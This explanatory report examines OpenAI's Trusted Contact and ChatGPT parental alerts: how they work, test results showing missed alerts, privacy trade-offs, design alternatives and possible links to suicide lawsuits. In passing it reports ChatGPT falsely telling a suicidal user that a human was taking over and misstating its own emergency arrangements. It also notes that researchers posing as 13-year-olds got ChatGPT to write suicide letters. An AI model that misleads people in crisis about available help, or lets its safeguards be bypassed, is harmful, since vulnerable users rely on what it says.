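OpenAI made parental controls available to all ChatGPT users on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the company had worked with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had written to it earlier that month about the recent deaths. Government pressure is therefore more directly connected to the parental alerts than to Trusted Contact.

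The parent and the teenager each need a ChatGPT account. Either can invite the other by email or phone, and the accounts link only if the other accepts. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The teenager's other parent therefore gets no alert, even if the linked parent is asleep or travelling.

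A parent who links their account to a teenager's can control settings such as memory, voice and the hours when the teenager can use ChatGPT, but can't read any chats. Linking also turns on alerts by default, though the parent can turn them off.

The simplest way for this system to fail is that nobody links the accounts. OpenAI hadn't published how many families had done so when ChatGPT for Teens came out in August 2026, one of several gaps listed in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. (The institute belongs to Common Sense Media.)

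A false age can also interfere with alerts. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13. According to Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026), OpenAI responded that it deliberately relies on several signals of age and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction.

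### What triggers a parental alert

When OpenAI's systems detect possible self-harm by a teenager with a linked account, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) noted that OpenAI didn't identify the reviewers at launch. A year later Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the reviewers were full-time employees and that the company aimed to notify parents within an hour of the teenager's message (Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*).

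OpenAI has since widened the alerts, which by late October 2026 covered:

- Serious self-harm concerns.
- Behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating. OpenAI announced this addition in August 2026. It applies to ordinary chats but not to Work or Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for office tasks and programming.
- The closure of a teenager's account over violent activity. OpenAI added this on 13 July 2026, in an update to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its original post. It said the alerts were not meant for fiction, gaming or general anger.

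Trained reviewers check the self-harm and eating concerns before an alert goes out, but OpenAI says the process for closed accounts may differ.

The parent learns the type of concern and where to find support, but sees nothing from the conversation. OpenAI accepted from the start that some alerts would be false alarms, and said it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent. It was also working out when to call emergency services if someone's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. On its October 2026 help page, OpenAI told parents to call emergency services and did not mention making such calls itself.

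### A test of the parental alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether the alerts arrive. Its testers posed as teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account before the conversation began. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and in all of them the testers explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The institute also ran a much larger set of prompts on older accounts over several weeks. Child psychiatrists had already decided which of those prompts warranted a crisis referral.

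| Accounts | Crisis content | Alerts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | Explicit disclosures in every conversation | 0 | |
| One account for a 13-year-old, before ChatGPT for Teens | 541 of 990 prompts | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| Another account for a 13-year-old, after the launch | 251 of 450 prompts | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

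The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious a single disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could describe a crisis for the first time without triggering an alert to their parents.

OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. It told the institute that alerts can start only about three hours after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and it added this delay to its help page. The institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusion.

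OpenAI's objection explains some of the missing alerts, but not those on the accounts linked for longer. The evidence for the institute's explanation is also weak, because its older accounts had both more history and more time to finish linking, and four alerts are too few to separate the two effects. The testers also couldn't tell whether the software had missed a conversation or a reviewer had looked at it and decided against an alert.

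The institute measured the long delays from the first crisis-level disclosure. A later message may have triggered the alert, in which case the review itself could have been quick, but a parent would still have heard three days after the first disclosure.

Neither alert sent after the launch gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the teenager had written the message minutes or hours earlier. ChatGPT also didn't repeat either alert when testers kept discussing the same topics, so a parent who missed the first would not have received another. By comparison, the institute found that some mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

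A teenager whose parent gets no alert may not see a hotline number either. In the same tests, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary. OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18, but an increase doesn't show how often ChatGPT still omits it. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) noted that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and from other companies whose products it evaluates.

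The institute tested only parental alerts. Trusted Contact may have the same weaknesses, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the two systems use the same classifiers or thresholds.

### Setting up Trusted Contact

An adult user opens ChatGPT's settings, selects "Trusted contact" and enters the contact's name and email address. A phone number is optional but recommended. The user then ticks a consent box, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. The user and the contact must both be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea, and each account can have only one contact.

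ChatGPT sends the chosen contact an invitation that explains the role and includes the user's name and contact details. The invitation can arrive by email, text message, WhatsApp or inside ChatGPT, though the contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account. The contact has one week to accept, and the feature stays off until they do.

An invitation can easily go unanswered if it reaches an old email address or a spam folder, or if the person wants to think about it and then forgets. If a week passes without a reply, ChatGPT tells the user to choose someone else. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* explains that the user gets the same vague message whether the person declined, was too young or never replied. This spares both sides an awkward conversation, but the user may not realise that a willing friend missed the email. Someone who declines can't receive another invitation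 from the same user, even if they change their mind.

OpenAI recommends that users talk to the person first, which would prevent many of these problems. But users then have to tell someone, at least in general terms, that they might one day need help.

According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, Trusted Contact works only on personal accounts, not on ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, the versions for workplaces and educational institutions. A student who confides in ChatGPT through a university account therefore isn't covered, even if they have set up a contact on a personal account.

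The feature also didn't work in spoken conversations as of September 2026, though OpenAI told NPR it was working on this. When an NPR producer asked ChatGPT's voice version about Trusted Contact, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. It described Trusted Contact correctly only after a reporter insisted that the feature existed. The Shamblin and Enneking families allege that ChatGPT was also wrong about its own emergency arrangements in 2025.

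### From a flagged conversation to a message

Software looks for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that signals a serious safety concern. If it misses one, no alert goes out. This can easily happen when danger emerges slowly over a long conversation.

Trusted Contact alerts may cover fewer situations than they did at launch. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that talk of self-harm could lead to an alert. By August, its help page referred only to suicide, both in its description of the trigger and in the sample alert. OpenAI may have changed its rules or just its wording. If it changed the rules, talk of self-harm without suicidal intent might not lead to an alert to a trusted contact, although parental alerts still cover self-harm in general.

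ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact, encourages them to contact that person directly, and suggests some opening lines. According to the help page, a conversation can't go to human review for a Trusted Contact alert unless the user has received this warning.

The warning protects the user's privacy, and it could be enough by itself if it gets the user to phone a friend. But it could also make the user stop writing or try to take back what they said. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether doing so during a review cancels the alert.

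A user may also take "may notify" as a promise. Joshua Enneking's family says he waited for police who never came. Someone who sees this warning could likewise wait for a friend who hasn't been alerted, because the reviewers either decided against it or haven't finished. OpenAI doesn't describe any later message telling the user what the reviewers decided.

Trained reviewers then judge whether the conversation may show a serious safety situation. They may dismiss a real emergency. OpenAI says it tries to complete these reviews in under an hour, but it hasn't published how often it does.

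The target for Trusted Contact covers only the time the review takes, while the target Jonas gave for parental alerts counts from when the teenager sends the message. If the software is slow to detect the danger, OpenAI can meet the review target and still alert the contact hours late.

Zane Shamblin's last conversation shows why it matters how early the software flags a conversation. If Trusted Contact had existed and the software had flagged his first possible reference to suicide, at about 11:40 pm, an alert could have gone out by about 12:40 am. That was almost three and a half hours before he wrote that he was about to act. If the software had flagged only that later message, just after 4 am, a review lasting close to an hour would almost certainly have been too late.

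If the reviewers are concerned enough, ChatGPT sends the contact a message. The launch announcement listed email, text message and in-app notification as the possible channels, and OpenAI has since added WhatsApp.

The sample message OpenAI published names the user and says they recently discussed suicide in a way that may be seriously concerning. It asks the contact to get in touch with the user, reassures the contact that they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe, and warns that the system may have misread the conversation. It also tells the contact to call emergency services or a crisis line if they fear immediate danger.

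The sample alert contains no quotations or summary of the chat, and it leaves out when the chat took place and whether the user mentioned a plan or a time. This protects the privacy of someone who told ChatGPT things they would never tell a friend. But the contact has to ask to find out whether the person has had dark thoughts for weeks or may act tonight, even if the reviewers could tell.

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to listen before trying to solve anything and to ask plainly about suicide, because research shows that asking doesn't make suicidal thoughts more likely. If they can't reach the user, it suggests trying another way or asking someone else who might be able to check.

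The contact may not see the message in time if their phone is on silent, or they may mistake it for a scam, especially if they accepted the role a year ago. OpenAI doesn't describe notifying anyone else or following up if the contact doesn't respond. The company says Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that users shouldn't rely on it alone.

A false alarm is also hard to clear up. The alert contains no chat text, so the contact can't see for themselves that the system wrongly flagged the conversation.

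### Changing or leaving the arrangement

A user can remove a contact in settings, and ChatGPT sends that person a short notice. To correct a contact's phone number, the user has to remove the contact and add them again. The contact then gets a new invitation with another week to accept, and no alerts can go out in the meantime. A user who doesn't check that the contact has accepted could lose the feature.

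Contacts can also remove themselves, but it takes longer. At launch, OpenAI said they could do this at any time through its help centre. In practice, they have to write to OpenAI's support team, and the removal can take up to a week. Until then, an alert could still go to someone who no longer wants the role, perhaps because they have fallen out with the user or are unwell. Once the contact is removed, ChatGPT tells the user that the person can't be their contact at this time and encourages them to choose another.

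### What OpenAI keeps about contacts

When a user adds a trusted contact, OpenAI receives that person's name, email address and possibly phone number before the person has agreed to anything. The contact may never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI also records whether they accept the invitation, decline it or let it expire, and whether they later leave.

OpenAI says it uses this information only to run the feature and keep it secure. The company keeps the data as long as it is needed to manage the invitation or relationship, and sometimes longer for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons. It may share the data with affiliated companies, service providers and, in some circumstances, the authorities.

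Where the law requires a legal basis for handling personal data, OpenAI relies mainly on its "legitimate interests" in protecting people's lives and safety. European data protection law lets companies use this basis without asking for consent, which suits these invitations because the invited contact hasn't yet had a chance to give it. The contact can object by declining the invitation or by leaving the role after accepting.

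OpenAI doesn't give a fixed deadline for deleting the details of someone who declined an invitation. It presumably has to keep some of them to stop the same user from inviting that person again.

### How the two systems compare

| | Parental alerts | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The parent and the teenager, since both must agree to link | The user, though the contact must accept |
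| Who gets the alert? | One linked parent or guardian | One adult named by the user |
| What triggers an alert? | A serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, or an account closure over violence | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern |
| Does ChatGPT warn the user first? | OpenAI doesn't mention a warning | Yes, before human review |
| Who can switch it off? | The parent can turn off alerts, and either side can unlink | The user can remove the contact, and the contact can leave through OpenAI's support team |

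Parental alerts are voluntary for the teenager, who can refuse to link accounts with a parent or end the link at any time without the parent's permission. ChatGPT notifies the parent when a teenager unlinks, but the alerts stop. The Raines requested a much stronger measure, in which OpenAI would report every minor's suicidal thoughts to their parents.

The alerts also end when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as an adult. ChatGPT notifies the parent and the teenager and unlinks their accounts, but it doesn't make the parent a trusted contact. To keep the same parent informed, the user has to send an invitation from the Trusted Contact settings, and the parent has to accept it within a week.

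## Why is Trusted Contact limited to adults who choose it?

In its post of 26 August 2025, OpenAI suggested two kinds of emergency contact, one that users could opt into and one that teenagers could name with parental oversight. The opt-in idea became Trusted Contact. OpenAI hasn't released the version for teenagers and doesn't seem to have explained why.

In August, OpenAI wrote that "people" might opt in, without mentioning age, so the limit to adults came later. It also raised a milder option, in which ChatGPT would suggest wording but the user would have to click once to message or call a saved friend or relative.

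### What became of the two proposals

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI listed trusted contacts among four areas of work and previewed its plans for the next 120 days. It hoped to launch as many of the improvements as possible that year but warned that some would take longer. It gave details only of its plans for teenagers, and it released parental controls before the end of September.

The opt-in contact took much longer. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) announced that the feature was coming soon for "adult users", and the company launched Trusted Contact ten weeks later.

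As of late November 2026, OpenAI still let teenagers invite only a parent or guardian, not a contact of their own choosing. When it introduced ChatGPT for Teens that August, it didn't mention any other kind of contact.

OpenAI may believe that parental controls already meet this need for teenagers, since a teenager can start the linking process and a parent is always involved. But the August proposal would have given teenagers a choice they don't have now. Read literally, it could have let them choose an aunt, a teacher or an adult brother.

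### Privacy for adults, protection for teenagers

In August 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, and it cited the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions." The policy made no exception for minors, and it is the earliest sign of how OpenAI weighed privacy against safety.

That changed within weeks. In an interview with Tucker Carlson, reported by Fortune (2025) on 11 September, Altman said OpenAI might call the authorities if a minor talked seriously about suicide and the company couldn't reach the parents. He said this wasn't a "final position" and would conflict with privacy. Five days later, in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of any under-18 user with suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent.

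In a companion post published the same day, *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI was more cautious and said only that it "may involve law enforcement". At the end of the month, OpenAI was still working out the process. It's unclear whether the company ever implemented one.

Altman's essay explains why OpenAI treats adults and teenagers differently. He wrote that "we prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". For adults, he emphasised privacy and freedom. He compared conversations with AI to those with a doctor or lawyer, and OpenAI staff summed up the principle of freedom as "Treat our adult users like adults". In his example, ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but shouldn't discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing.

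He said OpenAI might send threats to someone's life to human review, and he limited freedom to uses that don't cause harm, so he didn't quite rank an adult's privacy above an adult's safety. But he proposed contacting families only when suicidal users were under 18. An opt-in alert fits this approach well because the adult gives up some privacy voluntarily.

OpenAI's critics can also use the comparison with doctors to argue that if the company wants its users to have a patient's confidentiality, it should accept something like a therapist's duty. Laura Reiley's 29-year-old daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Reiley told RTÉ's *Behind the Story*, an Irish podcast, that a human therapist has some obligation to escalate when a patient is in danger, while ChatGPT has none.

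OpenAI could answer that a therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions before deciding, while its reviewers have only text from someone who may be writing fiction. That's a good reason to be careful about what counts as an emergency, but a weaker reason for never alerting anyone, especially when ChatGPT has months of earlier conversations with the same person.

Two weeks after Altman's essay, *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* (Belanger, 2025) reported that some adult users were also pushing for fewer restrictions. Public pressure therefore gave OpenAI reasons both to add safeguards and to let adults refuse them.

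#### Telling adults and teenagers apart

To apply different rules to teenagers, OpenAI has to identify them. It began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The software estimates whether a user is under 18 based on their stated age, how long their account has existed, the times of day they are active and how they use ChatGPT. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage rules. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can restore the adult version by taking a selfie for Persona, an identity-checking company.

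Age prediction can change how ChatGPT responds to a 15-year-old, but it can't identify the 15-year-old's parents. OpenAI still needs a linked account to send a parental alert, so Altman's promise to contact parents is much narrower in practice than it sounded. Teenagers with no linked parent lose the most from limiting Trusted Contact to adults. They get stricter content rules, but nobody outside the chat gets an alert.

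### How much the experts influenced the design

OpenAI says it developed Trusted Contact with outside experts, including a network of more than 260 physicians, the American Psychological Association, and its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The company has published little of what they recommended.

The clearest account of the council's work is about parental controls. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), dated 14 October, says that individual members helped the company decide which controls to build first, how to notify parents, and what tone the messages should take. OpenAI had been consulting many of them informally since earlier that year, so some could have discussed an opt-in contact before August. But OpenAI doesn't say that any did, and it wrote that it remains responsible for its own decisions.

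The council's membership is a weakness here. It includes researchers on child development, psychology and digital mental health. But ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* reports that Ars Technica found it striking that none of the eight members was a suicide prevention specialist. OpenAI says it also took guidance from suicide prevention organisations when it built Trusted Contact.

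The APA's public advice fits the division by age. In OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), APA chief executive Arthur Evans encouraged developers to take "a more protective approach for younger users" and said trusted adults should supervise young people's use of AI. On the launch page for Trusted Contact, OpenAI quoted him as favouring a design that helps people choose someone in advance while "preserving their choice and autonomy".

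Evans's support is evidence that a leading professional body finds the opt-in design reasonable. It doesn't show that the APA compared the design with others or advised OpenAI before the company had decided. The APA also has a partnership with OpenAI, so this isn't an outside review. Evans spoke of "trusted adults", which includes more than parents, so his advice doesn't rule out letting a teenager choose an adult other than a parent.

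Better support for letting users choose a contact in advance comes from people who have been suicidal themselves. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues ran focus groups in 2026 with members of their peer support groups, and the participants wanted to name someone in advance "while they were thinking clearly", she told NPR. The participants already valued human support, so they can't speak for people who have told nobody they are suicidal. Their idea also works only if the choice lasts into a crisis, but ChatGPT lets users remove their contact at any time.

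### The alternatives to an opt-in for adults

Any alert depends on OpenAI detecting the danger. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported in October that parental alerts performed poorly, which would be a problem for every design below. The designs differ in who receives the alert and whether the user can refuse.

#### Alerts on by default

Parental alerts are on by default, but Trusted Contact can't be, because OpenAI doesn't know whom to notify about an adult until the adult names someone. The practical equivalent would be for ChatGPT to ask every adult to name a contact or decline, perhaps when they open an account.

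The best argument against relying on people to turn on Trusted Contact themselves is that most people never explore their settings, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to start. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. Someone who feels that way may be especially reluctant to ask a friend to be their trusted contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

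But OpenAI would then collect the names and email addresses of a huge number of friends and relatives, very few of whom would ever receive an alert. Some users would enter any name to get past the screen. A controlling partner might insist on being the contact, though that can happen with the current feature too.

European data protection law may also help explain the opt-in design. It treats health information as especially sensitive and usually requires explicit consent before a company shares it. Telling a friend that someone has discussed suicide probably falls under that rule. OpenAI hasn't given this reason, but a company that wanted one feature for most of the world would have had to consider the law.

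These objections are serious for a setting that people don't notice, but much weaker for a clear question that users can skip. Users would still have the choice that Altman and Evans valued, and OpenAI could add the question without changing anything else about Trusted Contact.

#### Compulsory alerts

The Shamblins and Stephanie Gray asked for alerts that users couldn't refuse. Sophie Rottenberg's death is perhaps the best argument for such alerts, although her parents chose not to sue.

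Sophie had moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, and they had helped her find a therapist and other doctors. She hid the depth of her distress from all of them and from her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). The television station WKBW reported that she had told ChatGPT to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals. ChatGPT recommended professional help and the 988 crisis line anyway. It's hard to imagine her choosing to turn on Trusted Contact.

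An alert could have given Sophie's family time to act. Reiley told Hepburn, who hosts the podcast CrisisTalk, that Sophie had written to ChatGPT about killing herself after Thanksgiving. Sophie died in early February, more than two months after the holiday.

But Sophie's wish for secrecy is also the main argument against compulsory alerts. If she had known that ChatGPT would tell her parents, she might not have confided in it, or she could have used another chatbot or account. Reiley thinks that without ChatGPT her daughter would have opened up more to the people around her. If so, making ChatGPT less confidential might have helped even without an alert. Other people in Sophie's position might tell nobody, and then no one could encourage them to get help. None of the studies or statements that OpenAI has published on Trusted Contact measures which reaction is more common.

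Compulsory alerts could also be dangerous for people with abusive relatives. Telling a violent husband that his wife is suicidal gives him something to use against her, and it reveals that she has been talking to ChatGPT about her life. Under the opt-in design, she can name her sister instead. If the law required an alert and she had named nobody, OpenAI would have to guess from her chats who was close to her, and the husband might look like the obvious choice.

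Limiting the feature to people who choose it also reduces the reviewers' workload. OpenAI's figures suggest that about 0.15% of its 900 million users, or 1.35 million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each person, the work would take 112,500 hours a week, or about 2,800 full-time reviewers. If only 1% of those people had a trusted contact, about 28 reviewers would be enough. OpenAI has never said that cost influenced the design, but an opt-in feature is far easier to run with what it calls "a small team".

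A court or legislature could avoid some of these problems with a narrower rule that requires an alert only when a user describes a definite plan, and only to someone the user has already named. That would protect the wife in the example, but it would not help someone like Sophie, who had named nobody.

#### Calling emergency services

Unlike the Shamblins, Reiley wanted the chatbot to be able to alert the authorities. She gave RTÉ the example of someone saying they will kill themselves "next Tuesday". This would help people who have nobody to name as a contact. Emergency responders are also available overnight, when a friend's phone may be on silent, and they know what to do when they arrive.

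If the system raises a false alarm, a friend makes an awkward phone call, but the authorities may send police to the user's home. That can be frightening or worse, particularly for a person in a mental health crisis. OpenAI may also not know where the user is, because an internet connection gives a rough location at best and the address on a credit card may be out of date.

OpenAI's stated objection was privacy, which is less convincing when someone is about to die. Altman accepted this for minors. A 17-year-old's conversation is as private as an 18-year-old's, so the different treatment must come from the belief that adults have a stronger right to refuse help. Many people hold that belief, but it's harder to apply to an adult whose crisis may have impaired their judgement and who might be grateful a week later that someone intervened.

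Wilcox suggested a less drastic option to NPR, in which a trained counsellor from a service such as 988 could join the conversation and ask, "Can I help?" The user wouldn't need to have enrolled, no relative would find out, and a false alarm would usually end with the user saying they were fine. ChatGPT falsely told Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over, and this option would make such a handover possible.

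This alternative would probably do more than the others for people who hide their distress from their families. It would still need many trained counsellors, who would read part of a conversation that the user had thought was private. In August 2025 OpenAI was considering a similar idea, a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, but it said this would take "time and careful work".

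#### A contact chosen by the teenager

Some teenagers are in distress because of their parents, and others can't bear the thought of their parents finding out. Both can refuse to link accounts with a parent, and then nobody gets an alert. They might accept an aunt or a school counsellor as a contact instead, and alerting that person would be far better than alerting no one.

Teenagers can choose the wrong contact. Requiring the contact to be an adult would rule out a classmate, but not an adult who was grooming the teenager. ChatGPT would then alert that adult when the teenager was most vulnerable. Even a well-meaning family friend might keep the alert from the parents.

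Parental oversight, which OpenAI included in its August proposal, deals with much of this, because a parent could reject an unsuitable contact. But a teenager with an abusive parent would then need that parent's approval. OpenAI could instead let teenagers choose from people whose jobs involve protecting children, such as school staff. It would have to verify who those people were, and the school would have to be willing to receive messages at night and during the holidays.

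For a teenager who gets on well with a parent, a separate contact adds little to parental alerts, except as a backup when the parent is asleep. It would mostly help teenagers who won't link with a parent, but OpenAI would also have the most trouble deciding who should approve their choice of contact. This could well be why the idea stalled, though the company hasn't said so.

### What connects the lawsuits to this design

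The main evidence that the Raines' suit led to Trusted Contact is that OpenAI published its August post the same day the suit was filed. Belanger wrote that the company "seemed to publicly respond" to the suit. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to "share more now".

By OpenAI's own account, people's suffering affected when it published. That doesn't mean the suit changed what OpenAI planned to build. The company had written about emotional distress a few weeks earlier, and in September it said that the work was "already underway". But a sentence saying that a company is "considering" a feature takes only a few minutes to add, so without the earlier drafts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they already included the opt-in contact.

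OpenAI was also under pressure before the Raines sued. Fortune (2025) noted that researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had posed as 13-year-olds and got ChatGPT to write suicide letters to parents, siblings and friends. They published their findings earlier in August. In The New York Times' *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), Reiley described her daughter's death and asked whether the chatbot should have reported the danger. On 22 August, four days before OpenAI's post, RTÉ published her call for alerts to the authorities.

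This makes the timeline less puzzling. The November suits came too late to inspire the opt-in idea, but a well-publicised case about an adult had already included a demand that someone be told. OpenAI's post even addressed Reiley's specific request by explaining why the company wasn't calling the police about self-harm. That could be a coincidence, since OpenAI didn't name her or Sophie, and any company writing about suicide would probably have had to discuss police involvement.

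The lawsuit may also have contributed to Trusted Contact indirectly, through parental alerts. OpenAI wrote on the launch page that Trusted Contact "builds on" them. If the suit pushed OpenAI to hire reviewers and write alerts for parents sooner, it also made an adult version easier to build. But OpenAI said it had begun work on family features earlier in 2025. Its competitor Character.AI, which several families blamed for teenagers' deaths, had introduced similar parental controls in March, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI may have been catching up with a rival as well as reacting to a lawsuit.

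The February 2026 announcement can support either the view that the lawsuits prompted the feature or the view that OpenAI developed it independently. OpenAI described the feature first, then used the word "Separately" to introduce the court's coordination of the lawsuits. It said it would keep improving ChatGPT "independent of any litigation". Futurism linked the two, reporting that OpenAI had announced the feature "as it fights a growing stack" of lawsuits. The announcement came 24 days after the coordination order, and OpenAI was already promising the feature "soon", so it had probably started work before the order.

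OpenAI did not mention any lawsuits when it launched Trusted Contact in May. That is weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't influence the feature. OpenAI is denying in court that it is responsible for the deaths, so it has a reason not to credit the plaintiffs with the idea.

| Possible link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recent cases made OpenAI publish its August 2025 post sooner | Documented | OpenAI said so |
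| The Raines' suit was one of those cases | Inferred | The dates match, but OpenAI named nobody |
| The suit or Reiley's campaign gave OpenAI the opt-in idea | Unknown | OpenAI hasn't published when the idea arose |
| Trusted Contact developed from parental alerts | Documented | OpenAI said so at the launch |
| The suit made OpenAI release parental alerts sooner | Inferred | They came a month later, but OpenAI says it had already begun work on family features |
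| OpenAI made the feature opt-in to respect adults' privacy and freedom | Inferred | It fits Altman's essay, though he didn't discuss contacts for adults |
| Experts recommended opt-in over other designs | Unknown | OpenAI published endorsements but not the advice itself |
| OpenAI excluded teenagers because they had parental alerts | Inferred | Its help pages send under-18s to parental controls |
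| The suits about adults affected the launch date | Unknown | They preceded the launch by six months, and OpenAI denies no specific link |

The plaintiffs' lawyers may be able to fill some of these gaps through discovery. The most useful documents would be drafts of the August post and records showing when OpenAI assigned staff to the feature. Notes from whoever decided to restrict it to adults would help explain what happened to the contact OpenAI once considered for teenagers.

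## Would Trusted Contact reach the people most at risk?

The people whose deaths led to the first lawsuits all died before OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, so nobody can know whether it would have helped them. But the feature's rules show who could have used it and what else would have had to happen for it to help.

### Applying the rules to the people in the lawsuits

Adam Raine, 16, and Amaurie Lacey, 17, were too young to enrol in Trusted Contact. Parental alerts are the nearest equivalent for their age. To receive them, a parent would have had to learn that they existed and ask to link accounts, and the boy would have had to agree. Both boys first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, which gives a parent little reason to think about crisis alerts. OpenAI's software and reviewers would then have had to recognise the danger. If the Raines' figures for flagged messages are right, Adam's chats contained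 many messages that the software could have detected months before he died, and an early alert would have given his parents weeks to respond.

At 23, Zane Shamblin would have been old enough to enroll in Trusted Contact. He would have had to do so before his last night, and the person he chose would have had to accept. An alert could have helped that night only if the software had flagged the conversation early, the reviewers had agreed quickly, and the contact had seen a message after midnight and reached him. An alert would have had a better chance more than a month earlier, when Zane described his despair in another chat, because the contact could have missed the message overnight and still called the next day.

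Joshua Enneking, 26, may have been the easiest of the three adults to detect. His family says he spent hours describing his plans to ChatGPT because he thought this would bring the police. If so, he wanted someone to come, and he might have agreed to name a contact. But he would have had to do so before that day. ChatGPT would also have had to tell him that a friend might get a message and that OpenAI wasn't sending the police.

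Joe Ceccanti was 48, and his wife, Kate Fox, would have been an obvious choice of trusted contact. She told The New York Times in November 2025 that he had become convinced ChatGPT was sentient, had a psychotic break and went into hospital twice in the months before he died. She already knew he was seriously ill, but she could still have learned from an alert that he was talking to ChatGPT about suicide, if he was and the software detected it.

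Trusted Contact does not send an alert about a user's delusions unless the user also talks about suicide. This limit matters for the adults who survived and sued. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts that at about 560,000 people.

### How many users are at risk in a given week?

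The best available figure is OpenAI's estimate, in the same post, that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Decoder applied this to about 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. NPR used 900 million, which OpenAI reached in late February 2026, and got 1.35 million.

OpenAI has since passed one billion weekly users, which would put the figure at 1.5 million. That is probably a little high for ChatGPT alone, because CTV News reports that the billion covers all of OpenAI's products, including its programming tool Codex. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, however, treats the billion as ChatGPT's own total.

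The 0.15% is much less certain than the number of users. It dates from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved. The figure leaves out people who only hint at suicide. It may also include people who aren't in danger, such as novelists. Even a small error rate would distort the figure because so few users are counted. If the system wrongly counted one user in every 2,000, those users would make up a third of the 0.15%.

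Some of these users can't enrol in Trusted Contact because they are under 18 or use ChatGPT through an employer or university. The figure also covers only one week. The number of people who show these signs over a year must be larger, though OpenAI hasn't published an estimate.

### How many of them would an alert reach?

This example starts from the 1.2 million figure. The last three rates are assumptions, chosen only to show how the steps combine.

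| Step | Rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week | 0.15% of 800 million (OpenAI's estimate) | 1,200,000 |
| Have named a contact | 2% (assumed) | 24,000 |
| The contact has accepted | 80% (assumed) | 19,200 |
| OpenAI detects the danger and sends an alert | 70% (assumed) | 13,440 |

On these assumptions, alerts would go out for about 13,400 people, or 1.1% of those at risk. Starting from 1.5 million people would raise the number to 16,800 but leave the share at 1.1%.

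Enrolment limits coverage far more than acceptance or detection does. If every contact accepted and OpenAI detected every case, alerts would still cover only 2% of the people at risk. If enrolment rose to 10% and nothing else changed, they would cover 5.6%.

#### Is 2% a reasonable guess for enrolment?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people have enrolled or how many alerts it has sent. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR in 2026 that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. OpenAI has published usage figures for teenagers, though. In October 2026 it said that they spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). That average is little help in judging the risk to someone like Adam Raine, who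 by his family's account was averaging 3.7 hours a day a month before he died.

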